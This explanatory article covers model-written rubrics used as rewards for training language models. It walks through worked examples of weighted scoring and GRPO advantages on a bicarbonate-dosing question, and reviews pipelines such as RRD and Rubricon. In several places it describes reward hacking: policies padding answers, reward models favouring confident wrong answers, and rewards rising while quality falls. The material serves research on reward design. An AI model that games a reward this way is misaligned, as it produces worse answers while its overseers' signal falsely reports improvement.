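# Model-Written Rubrics and Checklists as Rewards for Open-Ended Tasks

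## What is a rubric reward, and why have a model write the rubric?

A rubric reward is a score used to train a language model, based on how well a piece of text meets a written list of criteria. Teachers mark essays in a similar way, with a sheet that lists what a good essay contains and how many points each feature earns. When developers train a language model, other models now do much of the work of writing and applying the criteria. One model, the rubric writer, drafts a list for each prompt. Another, the judge, decides whether an answer meets the criteria, and the resulting score is used to train a third. Developers use the method mainly for tasks without an answer key, such as medical advice, research planning and essay writing.

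This training is reinforcement learning, and researchers call the model being trained the policy. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language model's action is to choose the next token, which is a word or part of one, and it builds an answer by doing this repeatedly. The policy has no reference answer to copy, so it produces its own answers, and some procedure gives each one a score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Training reinforces whatever raises the reward, whether or not the answers get better. When the reward rises while the answers move away from the quality its designers wanted to measure, researchers call it reward hacking.

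### Tasks with an answer key and tasks without one

In mathematics and programming, assigning the reward takes hardly any judgment. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used such rewards to train a model to reason. For mathematics problems with a definite result, the policy had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, and a simple rule compared it with the known answer. For competition programming, a compiler ran the policy's code against test cases. A format reward checked that the reasoning was between the proper tags, but no part of the reward assessed whether the reasoning was sound. The policy's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

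Checking a response against a reference answer works when the question has one correct answer, and the comparison takes little compute. But a worried patient could be given many different good replies, and comparing text strings can't separate them from bad ones. The quality of a reply also has several parts that can conflict, such as accuracy, completeness, tone, and a warning in the right place. A research plan is arguably even harder to score, since the only conclusive test is to carry it out. DeepSeek-AI reports that dependable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing, and that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit the longer training goes on. Where it had no reliable signal, the company paid people to create example answers and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps.

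### Reward models and marks out of ten

The older substitute for an answer key is a reward model. People pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. A neural network learns to predict their choices, and its output serves as the reward for new answers. The method is attractive because nobody has to write down what makes an answer good. But without written criteria, the network relies on whatever features happen to predict the choices. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) names length as the most common of these features. Policies learn to pad their text with repeated statements, complex formatting and empty phrases.

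Better reward models have not solved the problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the leader of a prominent leaderboard. In one experiment, each model was given a wrong answer and a correct answer to a school mathematics problem. The correct answer was either concise (about 171 words on average) or padded (about 477). Padding doesn't change whether the answer is correct, so it should not affect the choice. An older reward model picked the padded correct answers at a high rate, even though it did no better than chance on answers of ordinary length. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against wordiness, made the opposite mistake and could rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

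All five also preferred a confident wrong answer to the same wrong answer with an admission of uncertainty, and their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer included such an admission. Training a policy on these preferences could discourage it from saying "I'm not sure, see a doctor", which is often the right medical advice. DeepSeek-AI used preference-based rewards for general conversation, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage, because using them for longer risked reward hacking.

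A developer can avoid the cost of collecting preference data by showing a capable language model the prompt and the answer and asking for a mark from 1 to 10. This is a form of rubric-free judging, in which the judge scores or compares answers for overall quality without seeing a rubric. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judge models on answers to 5,000 prompts and had each judge score every answer ten times. Even the most consistent judges gave their most frequent mark only 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40–50% of the time. The marks also clustered near the top of the scale, with two of the stronger judges averaging between 7 and 8 even on answers that the dataset labels as the worse of a pair. This clustering produced ties on the ten-point scale. A judge built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama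 3 gave both answers the same mark in about 27% of pairs, and one built on Qwen2.5 did so in about 44%.

The wording of the judging prompt also affects scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores shifted after changing only the order in which the prompt described the possible marks, or only their labels.

### From ten principles to a rubric for each prompt

Language models were trained with written criteria before per-prompt rubrics came into use. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They replaced the tens of thousands of human choices used in ordinary preference training with about ten written principles. A model produced two responses to a harmful prompt, and a model then chose the better one according to one of the principles. These choices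 were used to train a preference model, which supplied the reward. The criteria were explicit and open to inspection, but the same short list had to serve for every prompt, and it influenced the policy only through a learned reward model. According to *EvoRS* (2026), the field has since moved from broad principles to criteria for a single task or query.

Researchers used these narrower criteria for evaluation before anyone used them as rewards on a large scale. For *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), experts broke 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no questions. One instruction is to write ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, followed by a two-sentence summary. It has eight questions, including whether each review is just one sentence long, and the answer is "no" if even one review is longer. The score is the share of questions answered "yes". Three experts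 marked the output of five language models with these questions and also on a scale from 1 to 5. They agreed with one another more often when they used the questions, especially on the harder instructions.

A list of yes/no items like this is called a checklist. "Rubric" is a broader term for any list of criteria used to judge answers to one prompt, and the criteria usually have weights. Each entry in a checklist or rubric is called a criterion or an item.

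Writing the questions for the hotel instruction takes care but little expertise, because the instruction states its own requirements. A patient's question states almost none, so whoever writes the rubric has to know what a good reply would contain. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, is a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) report in the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* that 262 physicians wrote the benchmark's 48,562 criteria, which is nearly ten per conversation and about 185 per physician. A language model grades the replies, producing an overall score and separate scores on five axes of quality.

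After using rubrics to evaluate models, researchers began using them to train models. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), a language model wrote checklists for 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots. A judge scored each answer on each item from 0 to 100, with help from a small program for items that code could check, such as the number of commas. The weighted average of these scores determined which of two answers was better, and the policy was trained on the resulting pairs with direct preference optimization. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues instead used the rubric score directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, scoring new answers that the policy produced during training to questions from medicine and science.

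### The cost of expert criteria

HealthBench also shows why developers did not just keep hiring physicians to write rubrics. A benchmark needs its rubrics written once, for a few thousand prompts at most, while training needs a rubric for every prompt in a much larger collection, and more whenever that collection changes. The 130,000 instructions just mentioned are 26 times the number of conversations in HealthBench, so writing rubrics for that many medical prompts at the same rate per physician would take about 6,800 physicians. Chen and colleagues call the cost of expert writing prohibitive and describe it as the direct motive for automatic methods.

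Careful expert work is also slow because one expert is seldom enough. For *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for systems that write research reports, one expert drafted each rubric, a second worked with the first to improve it, and a third reviewed and adjusted the result. For *PRBench* (2025), experts in finance and law wrote the criteria and gave each one a weight between −10 and 10. An independent expert then checked each finished rubric criterion by criterion, and agreed with the writers on 93.9% of judgments about whether a criterion was valid.

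A language model can write a rubric for the cost of generating a few pages of text. Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write rubrics for 20,166 medical questions, which produced about 155,000 criteria, more than three times as many as HealthBench has. To supplement its medical knowledge, they also gave GPT-4o a reference answer to each question, a trusted answer that stood in for the expert. Training a small policy on model-written rubrics raised its HealthBench score. But the saving comes from removing the people who knew what a good answer contains, so the rubric writer and the reference answer must supply that knowledge.

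### From verdicts to a single number

Suppose that a rubric has *k* criteria. Each has a weight *w*, which expresses its importance, and the judge gives each a verdict *c*, equal to 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The reward that Gunjal and colleagues compute by what they call explicit aggregation is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

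The division keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however many criteria a rubric has. If the rubric has only one criterion, "the final answer matches the known answer", with a weight of 1, the formula returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. DeepSeek-AI applied this same check to mathematics. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is therefore the one-criterion case of a rubric reward, except that a simple rule can be used to check the answer, so no judge has to interpret it.

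An example from the medical data of Gunjal and colleagues illustrates the formula. A 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. His base deficit, a measure of how much alkali his blood lacks, is 40 milliequivalents per litre (mEq/L). The question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer gives 780 mEq for a full correction, which is the base deficit multiplied by the body weight and by 0.3, but only about 150 mEq for the first four hours, because correcting the acidosis too fast can do harm.

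The rubric has seven items, each in one of four categories. The rubric writer gave each item a number, from 5 down to −1, but for training the researchers replaced these numbers with one weight per category: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. The last column shows the verdicts on an invented answer that quotes the formula and its result, recommends 150 mEq, explains why the first dose is only partial and warns against overcorrection.

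| Item | Category | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies and applies the bicarbonate formula | Essential | 1.0 | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 | yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 | yes |
| Sets out the calculation step by step | Important | 0.7 | no |
| Works the patient's weight and blood values into the explanation | Important | 0.7 | no |
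| Notes that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 | no |
| Avoids the fault of leaving out the risks of rapid overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | yes |

The weights add up to 5.3. The answer meets items worth 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 3.6, so its reward is 3.6/5.3, or about 0.68. An answer that misses an Essential item loses only 1.0 point, so even an answer with the wrong dose can get most of the points.

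The model wrote the last item as a description of the fault, an answer that "does not mention the risks". Gunjal and colleagues explain that they score pitfall items in positive form, so "met" means that the answer avoids the fault. If the invented answer left out its warning, its score would drop from 0.68 to 2.7/5.3, about 0.51.

Despite its label, this item is a presence criterion, which rewards an answer for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a format. An absence criterion rewards leaving something out, such as a false claim or needless length. All seven items in the bicarbonate rubric are in practice presence criteria.

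Other researchers subtract points for faults. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), undesirable features carry negative weights, and the sum is divided by the total of the positive weights only. The rubric writer's original weights for the bicarbonate question (5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and −1) fit this scheme. The positive weights total 22, and the invented answer scores 14/22, about 0.64. Leaving out the warning would lower its score to 13/22, about 0.59. That is a drop of 0.05, compared with 0.17 under the category weights, so the choice of weights changes the penalty for the same missing safety warning by a factor of more than three.

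Implicit aggregation avoids having to choose numerical weights. The judge receives the prompt, the answer and the whole rubric with its category labels, and returns a single mark from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. The judge can weigh the items differently in each case, and can treat a dangerous dose as decisive, but the mark doesn't show which items earned it. The same ten-point scale produced many ties in the tests by Girrbach and colleagues, though here the judge has a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues consider fixed weights easier to interpret but brittle and hard to tune, and say the choice of method depends on the application.

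### From a score to a training signal

A reward of 0.68 does not by itself tell a training algorithm whether to encourage the answer. The question might be so easy that most answers score 0.9. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and which Gunjal and colleagues use, settles this by comparison. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, 16 in their experiments, and each answer's reward *r* becomes an advantage:

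advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

An older method, proximal policy optimization, estimates the expected reward with a second neural network, usually about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

Take a group of four answers to the bicarbonate question. Answer A is the one from the table. The other three are invented too.

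| Answer | Items met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | formula, dose, reason for partial correction, warning | 0.679 | +0.45 |
| B | the same, plus the step-by-step calculation and the note on the base deficit | 0.868 | +1.34 |
| C | dose, reason for partial correction, warning | 0.491 | −0.45 |
| D | reason for partial correction, warning | 0.302 | −1.34 |

The average reward is 0.585 and the standard deviation is 0.211. This standard deviation divides the sum of squared deviations by four, the size of the group. Dividing by three, as some software does, would shrink the advantages to 0.39 and 1.16. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate. Training now makes answers like B much more likely, answers like A somewhat more likely, and answers like C and D less likely. To keep the change small, GRPO limits how much an update can gain by shifting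 a token's probability, and it penalizes the policy for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

Three of the seven items did not affect the advantages. All four answers explained the partial correction and gave the warning, and none worked in the patient's blood values. An item that every answer meets, or that every answer misses, adds the same amount to each reward, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the average. If all four answers had met the same items, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the question. Ties between answers that a judge scores on a ten-point scale are a problem for the same reason. Subtracting the average also means that a rubric can either reward avoiding a fault or subtract the same weight for committing it, with the same result. The total of 5.3 cancels too, because it divides both the rewards and their standard deviation.

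The signal is also coarse. Every token of answer B receives the same +1.34, including those in any clumsy or mistaken sentence, because the calculation doesn't link a criterion to the words that met it.

The reward is computed from the judge's verdicts and the list of criteria, so a flaw in either can make it wrong. In judge error, the judge credits a criterion that the answer does not meet. In rubric omission, no criterion covers a quality that matters to the answer. *RARE* (2026) warns that training on such an incomplete list can permit reward hacking.

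## How does a language model write a rubric?

Developers always give the language model the task prompt when they ask it to write a rubric. Some also include a trusted answer, several answers of different quality, or rubrics that people wrote for similar prompts. The model has to guess more about what a good answer contains when it receives less of this material.

### What the rubric writer receives

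The simplest method gives the model only the prompt that the rubric is for. Dhole (2026) tried this in *RubricRAG* on conversations from HealthBench, using the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 to write the rubrics. Dhole instructed the model to act as a physician, list what an answer should do and what it must avoid, and give each item a positive or negative whole number of points. Scoring follows the negative-weight scheme shown earlier for the bicarbonate question.

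In one of these conversations, a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The model wrote ten rubric items. Five describe sensible advice, such as a transfer to a hospital that can operate, and carry 17 points in total. The other five describe avoiding faults, such as not downplaying the urgency, but carry −17 points in total when they should be positive. A judge that applied them literally would deduct 4 points from an answer for not downplaying the urgency, and an answer that met all ten items would score 0. Errors like this may help explain why human-written answers averaged −0.035 under prompt-only rubrics, compared with 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics. The sensible items were also generic and left out, for example, how to work with the staff on site while waiting for transport.

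A rubric written from the prompt alone can make a judge less accurate than no rubric at all. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o choose the better answer in 350 difficult pairs. It chose correctly 55.6% of the time without a rubric, 42.9% with rubrics written from the prompt alone, and 66.8% when the rubric writer also received eight sample answers. On a larger set of human preferences, however, the judge did slightly worse with the rubrics based on sample answers (64.7%) than without any (67.1%).

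Gunjal and colleagues give the models a reference answer along with each question. They instruct the models to base the rubric on expert knowledge, cover several sides of quality including common mistakes, rank the items by importance, and write items that a reader can check without outside help. They ask for 7 to 20 items, depending on the complexity of the question, each with a short title, a one-sentence description and a weight. The released rubrics average 7.5 items, so the models mostly stayed near the minimum.

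These instructions also explain why the "pitfall" item in the bicarbonate rubric was a presence criterion. They require every pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and a pitfall that begins with "Does not mention" describes the fault as a missing statement.

A short reference answer can supply only part of a rubric. One science question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and its reference answer is a single sentence choosing ethanol. The rubric has seven items, and only one could have come from that sentence. The rubric writer, OpenAI's o3-mini, drew the rest from the question and its own knowledge. The question also mentions "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers", and the model copied the word into an item worth 4 points.

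A detailed reference answer can also lead a model to write a rubric that penalizes other valid answers. In *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), one model compared answers with an expert's, and another turned each shortcoming into a new rubric item. The new items tended to require the expert's particular choices.

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show a language model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, labelled as such, and ask it for criteria that separate them. The model produces "hard rules", which the prompt states outright, and "principles", which are unstated qualities of a strong answer. If a prompt asks for a vivid character in fewer than two paragraphs, the paragraph limit is a hard rule and originality of expression is a principle.

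Liu and colleagues then filter the rubrics. They give the model that wrote each rubric the rubric and the two answers, and the model picks the better answer. If its choice contradicts the label, they discard the rubric. For prompts with more than two ranked answers, the model has to get at least half of the pairs right. This filter catches rubrics that favour the worse answer, but it is lenient. With a single pair, a model choosing at random would pass half the time, and a model that can recognise the better answer unaided could pass with a useless rubric.

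Another weakness is that the labels may be biased. For the medical prompts and many of the science ones, Liu and colleagues generated the answers with open models and used two reward models to rank them, so the rubrics for these prompts describe what reward models score highly. If a reward model gives higher scores to padding or false confidence, as some did in the tests by Fein and colleagues, the rubric writer may turn that bias into a criterion.

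To avoid generic rubrics, Dhole instead shows the model rubrics that experts wrote for similar prompts. A search model converts each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and finds the 20 nearest HealthBench conversations. Those conversations and their physician-written rubrics go into the instructions as examples. The model then wrote 12 items for the woman in labour. They were more specific to a place with few resources and closer to the physicians' list, and only one had the wrong sign.

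However, the new rubric repeats itself. Two items reward advice to move her to a better-equipped facility, and a third penalizes omitting it, so this one recommendation is worth 30 points in a rubric whose positive points total 57. Retrieval also requires a stock of expert rubrics, so it can extend experts' work but not replace it. The benefit may also depend on the rest of the instructions. Tkachenko and colleagues saw no improvement when they added expert rubrics for other tasks in the same dataset as examples, possibly because their long instructions already covered what the model could learn from them.

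### Merging, splitting and training

A single draft can miss things by chance, so some developers combine several. Tkachenko and colleagues describe RubricHub as merging criteria from several models and comparing high-quality answers. They tested a simpler version by pooling five drafts from one model. The pooled rubrics agreed with expert rubrics better than the selected single drafts did, but they averaged 103.2 items instead of 20.6. If the judge checks items one at a time, each extra item adds one call per answer. An item that appears in three drafts also counts three times.

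Removing the duplicates was difficult. The researchers asked a model several times which items were redundant. They lost distinct items when they deleted everything the model flagged at least once, but kept duplicates when they deleted only what it flagged every time.

Shen and colleagues' method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), starts from a single draft and splits its broad items. The rubric writer receives the prompt and eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. An item counts as too broad if more than two of the eight answers meet it, and the writer then proposes two finer ones. Filters discard a proposed item if it favours answers from a weaker model, Llama 3 8B, over those from GPT-4o, if existing items already cover at least 70% of its meaning, or if it contradicts an existing item. The process stops after 15 rejections. On the benchmark of difficult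 pairs, rubrics grew from an average of 7.4 items to about 20.

The researchers have a mathematical reason for wanting many items with little overlap. Suppose that each of *m* equally weighted items favours the better answer by the same average margin μ, with random error of variance σ², and that the errors of any two items have correlation ρ. The probability that the whole rubric picks the worse answer is then at most

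exp( −mμ² / (2σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]) )

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and each new item shrinks this bound by the same factor. If ρ is 0.2, seven items are equivalent to about 3.2 independent ones, and twenty are equivalent to about 4.2. Adding more items can never raise this number above 5.

For the same reason, Shen and colleagues give less weight to items whose scores are correlated. Their weights are proportional to Σ^(−1/2)**1**, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the item scores and **1** is a column of ones. For example, if two of three items with equal variance have a correlation of 0.8 and the third is independent of both, each of the two gets about three quarters of the third's weight. The calculation needs no human labels. But the bound holds only if every item favours the better answer, which the filters can't guarantee.

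Splitting can also go too far, because an item that most answers meet may be a basic requirement rather than too broad. In one test prompt, there are 10 apples today and someone ate one yesterday, and the model must say how many are left. The first draft of the rubric already covered the answer and the reason for it, so the items RRD added rewarded imaginative storytelling.

Another prompt asks for a sales email that is as short as possible. Its rubric started with seven items, including a 100-word limit, and grew to 30 items. The final version rewards statistics, a case study, a metaphor and an account of the technical tools involved. It drops the word limit and has only one vague item about concise language. No short email could meet all 30 items. Shen and colleagues present this as an example of better coverage, but they acknowledge that repeated splitting can produce items that reflect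 quirks of the sample answers.

A developer can also train the rubric writer itself. Liu and colleagues fine-tune a small model on their filtered rubrics to write new ones from the prompt alone. The Query-Specific Rubric Generator (QSRG) learns by reinforcement learning. According to Tkachenko and colleagues, its reward depends on whether its rubrics agree with human preferences and follow the required format, and on how a language model rates their quality. Dhole also trained a rubric writer, using GRPO to reward valid format, similarity to the physicians' rubrics, variety and suitable length. Retrieval without any training still produced scores that tracked the physicians' scores more closely than the trained writer's did. A trained rubric writer is also tied to the model it started from, whereas a developer who relies on instructions can switch to a better model when one appears.

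### Rubricon, step by step

Rubricon, from Handshake AI, combines several of these ideas without training the rubric writer. Tkachenko and colleagues first collect sample answers to the prompt, five from a stronger model (GPT-5.1) and three from a weaker one (Llama 3.1 8B). GPT-5.1 then writes five separate drafts of the rubric from the prompt, its own answers and any expert material that comes with the task. It labels each item Critical, Major or Minor, with weights of 5, 3 and 1.

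To choose a draft, a cheaper judge, GPT-5 mini, checks every sample answer against every item three times. An item's pass rate is the share of these verdicts that are "yes". The pipeline then computes a gap for each item:

gap = pass rate on the stronger model's answers − pass rate on the weaker model's answers

A positive gap suggests that the item favours better answers. The researchers call this gap the strong–weak edge and adapted it from the filter in RRD. The next table gives a worked example, using an invented draft of four items for the bicarbonate question. Each item has 15 verdicts on five stronger answers and 9 on three weaker ones.

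| Item | Stronger model | Weaker model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 12/15 = 0.80 | 3/9 = 0.33 | +0.47 |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe | 15/15 = 1.00 | 9/9 = 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Sets out the calculation step by step | 13/15 = 0.87 | 8/9 = 0.89 | −0.02 |
| Advises the reader to consult a specialist | 6/15 = 0.40 | 6/9 = 0.67 | −0.27 |

This draft's average gap is about 0.04. Rubricon keeps the draft with the highest average and sets the other four aside as a source of further items. The average is not weighted by the importance labels, so an item that every answer meets pulls it toward zero even if the item is critical.

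The pipeline then adds items in four steps and removes some in a fifth. The sizes are averages over four benchmarks.

| Step | What happens | Average items afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The pipeline keeps one of the five drafts | 20.6 |
| Gap fill | A model picks items from the unused drafts that check something new | 23.9 |
| Prompt coverage | A model lists the requirements stated in the prompt and writes items for any that the rubric lacks | 24.6 |
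| Negative probing | A model writes a poor answer that still meets every item, and its faults become new items | 28.3 |
| Completeness probing | A model tries to write a good answer that meets every item, and its omissions become new items | 31.0 |
| Pruning | The pipeline deletes misleading and shallow items | 26.7 |

Negative probing brought the largest single improvement in agreement with expert rubrics. A model first writes the weakest believable answer that would get full marks under the current rubric. A reviewer model, which sees the prompt and this answer but not the rubric, then lists concrete faults. Another model call turns the faults that the rubric doesn't already cover into new items. In this call, the model is told to avoid items that a correct answer could fail. It is also told not to demand names or figures that an answer would have to invent, because a judge that checks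 only for their presence would reward fabrication. Completeness probing uses the same kind of reviewer on an answer meant to be good. Both steps look for omissions in the rubric, but neither can add an item for a fault that the reviewer doesn't recognise.

Pruning deletes every item with a gap below −0.10. In the invented draft, this would remove the advice to consult a specialist but keep the step-by-step calculation. A second test deletes items that, in a model's judgment, a weak or evasive answer could pass. The researchers then repeat the adding and pruning once, which brings the average to 32.3 items.

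One of Rubricon's worked examples starts from a question about a friend whose throat is swelling after eating peanuts. Rubricon added four items to the chosen 19-item draft and then deleted seven. One of the added items penalized any answer that stated the diagnosis with certainty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had called the reaction anaphylaxis outright and failed the item, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had written that it "could be" anaphylaxis and passed. This put Gemini's answer ahead, although the physicians' rubric ranks Claude's higher. The item had a negative gap, so pruning deleted it, which restored the physicians' order.

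Pruning also deleted an item that told answers not to reassure the user that the friend could safely stay at home, even though the instructions for the second test exempt necessary safety items. Tkachenko and colleagues argue that future answers are unlikely to contain faults that no sample answer has. That is reasonable when the rubric ranks finished models, but during training the policy's answers keep changing. An item that every answer meets has no effect on the advantages, but it would affect them if some answers began to show the fault.

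### Are the stronger model's answers better?

The gap is a good guide only if the stronger model's answers are better on the point an item checks. GPT-5.1 is far more capable than Llama 3.1 8B, so its answers are very likely to be better overall, but they could still be too confident or longer than the user wants. Suppose four of GPT-5.1's five replies to the request for the shortest possible email exceed 100 words, while all three of Llama's stay below. An item setting a 100-word limit would have a gap of 0.20 − 1.00 = −0.80, and Rubricon would delete it even though the user asked for brevity.

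Shen and colleagues concede that the assumption can fail where people prefer caution, brevity, well-judged uncertainty or a refusal. They advise developers to turn off the filter in such domains, or to check items against several strong models. They also describe the filter as a sanity check that their method can do without. Rubricon depends more heavily on the gap, both to choose the draft and to prune it.

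Because the samples are so small, one chance failure by the stronger model can also cause a sound item to be deleted. If all three weaker answers meet the item and one of the five stronger answers fails it, the gap is 0.80 − 1.00 = −0.20.

The experiments are also somewhat circular, because GPT-5.1 supplies the stronger answers and sees them while writing the rubric. Items that describe features typical of its answers will tend to have positive gaps, whether or not those features are good. An item that catches a mistake typical of GPT-5.1 but not of Llama will have a negative gap and be removed. The RRD experiments suggest that a second strong model would help. When GPT-4o wrote rubrics from its own answers alone, the judge chose correctly in 62.3% of pairs, compared with 73.3% when half the samples came from Gemini.

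Pruning raised average agreement with expert rubrics across the four benchmarks, which supports the assumption, although the first round lowered agreement on consumer tasks. Pruning used both the gap test and the test for shallow items, so these results don't show how much the gap test contributed. The assumption is probably sound for items about facts and reasoning, where a more capable model is usually right more often, but it is much less safe for items that reward restraint.

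### Why each item has to stand alone

Rubricon's judge receives one answer and one item at a time, without the prompt or the rest of the rubric. This lets a small, cheap model judge the answers, but it limits what an item can contain. Tkachenko and colleagues instruct the rubric writer to make each item clear about what counts as a pass, self-contained, atomic (testing only one thing) and free of references to other items.

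Shen and colleagues give "Mentions the capital city of Canada" as an example of an item that isn't self-contained, because the judge would have to know the capital. Adding "is Ottawa" fixes it. Atomic items, which each check one thing, allow partial credit. If one item asks for both the Greek alphabet and the number of its letters, an answer with only the alphabet gets nothing, whereas two separate items would give it some credit. The Rubricon guide allows exceptions when the parts are useless alone, such as a latitude without its longitude.

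Self-contained rubric items require expertise from the rubric writer instead of the judge. RRD's instructions forbid the judge to use outside knowledge. If the rubric writer puts a wrong dose into an item, a judge that follows instructions will reward answers that give that dose and penalize answers that give the correct one.

These rules also make it hard to express how the parts of an answer depend on each other. A rubric writer can't say that the explanation of a dose earns points only if the dose is right, because that item would refer to another one. This is one reason a bicarbonate answer with the wrong dose can keep most of its points. It is just as hard to write a simple, separate check for whether the advice comes in order of urgency, or whether the amount of detail suits a frightened reader.

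Conditional items partly solve the problem, but judges can misread them. In another Rubricon example, a user in rural Nigeria asks whether the anaesthetic lidocaine is available locally. One item applied only if the answer mentioned the drug's status as an essential medicine. GPT-5.2's answer didn't mention this status, but the judge failed the answer anyway.

Rubricon's instructions also conflict on absence criteria. The guide for writing items recommends including some that begin with "Does not" to catch likely mistakes. The test for shallow items marks most prohibitions as suspect, because an answer that says nothing would pass them. It also marks items that reward hedging as suspect, and its example is an item that requires an answer to label its assumptions. An empty answer shouldn't earn points for avoiding mistakes, but deleting the prohibitions leaves a rubric made up mostly of presence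 criteria, which an answer can meet by adding text.

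## Does training on model-written rubrics make models better?

In six experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers trained language models on rubrics or checklists that other models wrote. In all six, the models did better on most tests after training. The strength of this evidence depends on how the models were tested. Rewards from the training rubrics are the weakest evidence, because training is designed to raise them. Scores on a rubric not used in training are better evidence, although a model usually still does the grading. Exact-answer tests can be scored without judging the quality of an answer, and human experts can notice qualities that no rubric covers. All six experiments include model-graded results on prompts outside the training set. Three also include exact-answer tests, and one includes comparisons by human experts.

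Two of the experiments drew their criteria from sources outside the rubric writer's knowledge. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) extracted rubrics from published research papers. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) had the rubric writer search for evidence before writing the rubric.

| Experiment | Model trained | Training prompts | Rubric writer |
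|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | About 20,000 medical or 20,000 science questions | GPT-4o or o3-mini |
| *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 130,000 instructions from chatbot users | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
| Goel and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,872 research goals in machine learning | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Shen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B | 4,000 prompts from chatbot users | GPT-4o |
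| Mei and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 1,000 research, science, health and writing prompts | GPT-5, Gemini or the policy itself |
| Tkachenko and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | 1,204 health prompts | The Rubricon or RRD pipeline |

### The reward during training

The largest gain reported in this literature is in training reward. Shen and colleagues used RRD rubrics, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and raised the reward of Qwen3-4B by up to 160% and that of Llama 3.1 8B by up to 60%. Two simpler ways of writing rubrics raised reward by only 10–20%.

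These percentages can't be compared directly, because each policy earned its reward on its own set of rubrics. RRD's items are narrower, so an untrained policy probably starts with a lower reward and has more room to improve. For example, a rise from 0.25 to 0.65 is a 160% increase, but a reward that starts at 0.75 can rise by at most 33%, to the maximum of 1.

A reward can also keep rising after it stops tracking quality. In the experiment by Goel and colleagues, the reward rose throughout training and gave no sign of a problem, but after about 120 steps the scores from a stronger judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, stopped tracking it. The researchers therefore used the model from step 100.

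### Health answers under physicians' rubrics

HealthBench is a more independent test, since physicians wrote its criteria. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps with GRPO and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for both the rewards and the final test. Their main baseline was a policy trained on direct marks from 1 to 10, which the same judge gave without a rubric. The best policy trained on rubrics used implicit aggregation, in which the judge gives a single mark for the whole rubric, and scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than the baseline, in relative terms.

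The researchers also tried using the same four general criteria for every prompt: correctness, completeness, concision and helpfulness. This did worse than rubrics written for each prompt, so the benefit came from the specific criteria and not just from giving the judge a list.

A second experiment separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers set aside 1,000 HealthBench prompts for testing and trained on about 3,500 of the others.

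| What the policy learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating the expert answers | 20.4% |
| A direct mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| A mark from 1 to 10 for how well the answer compares with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |

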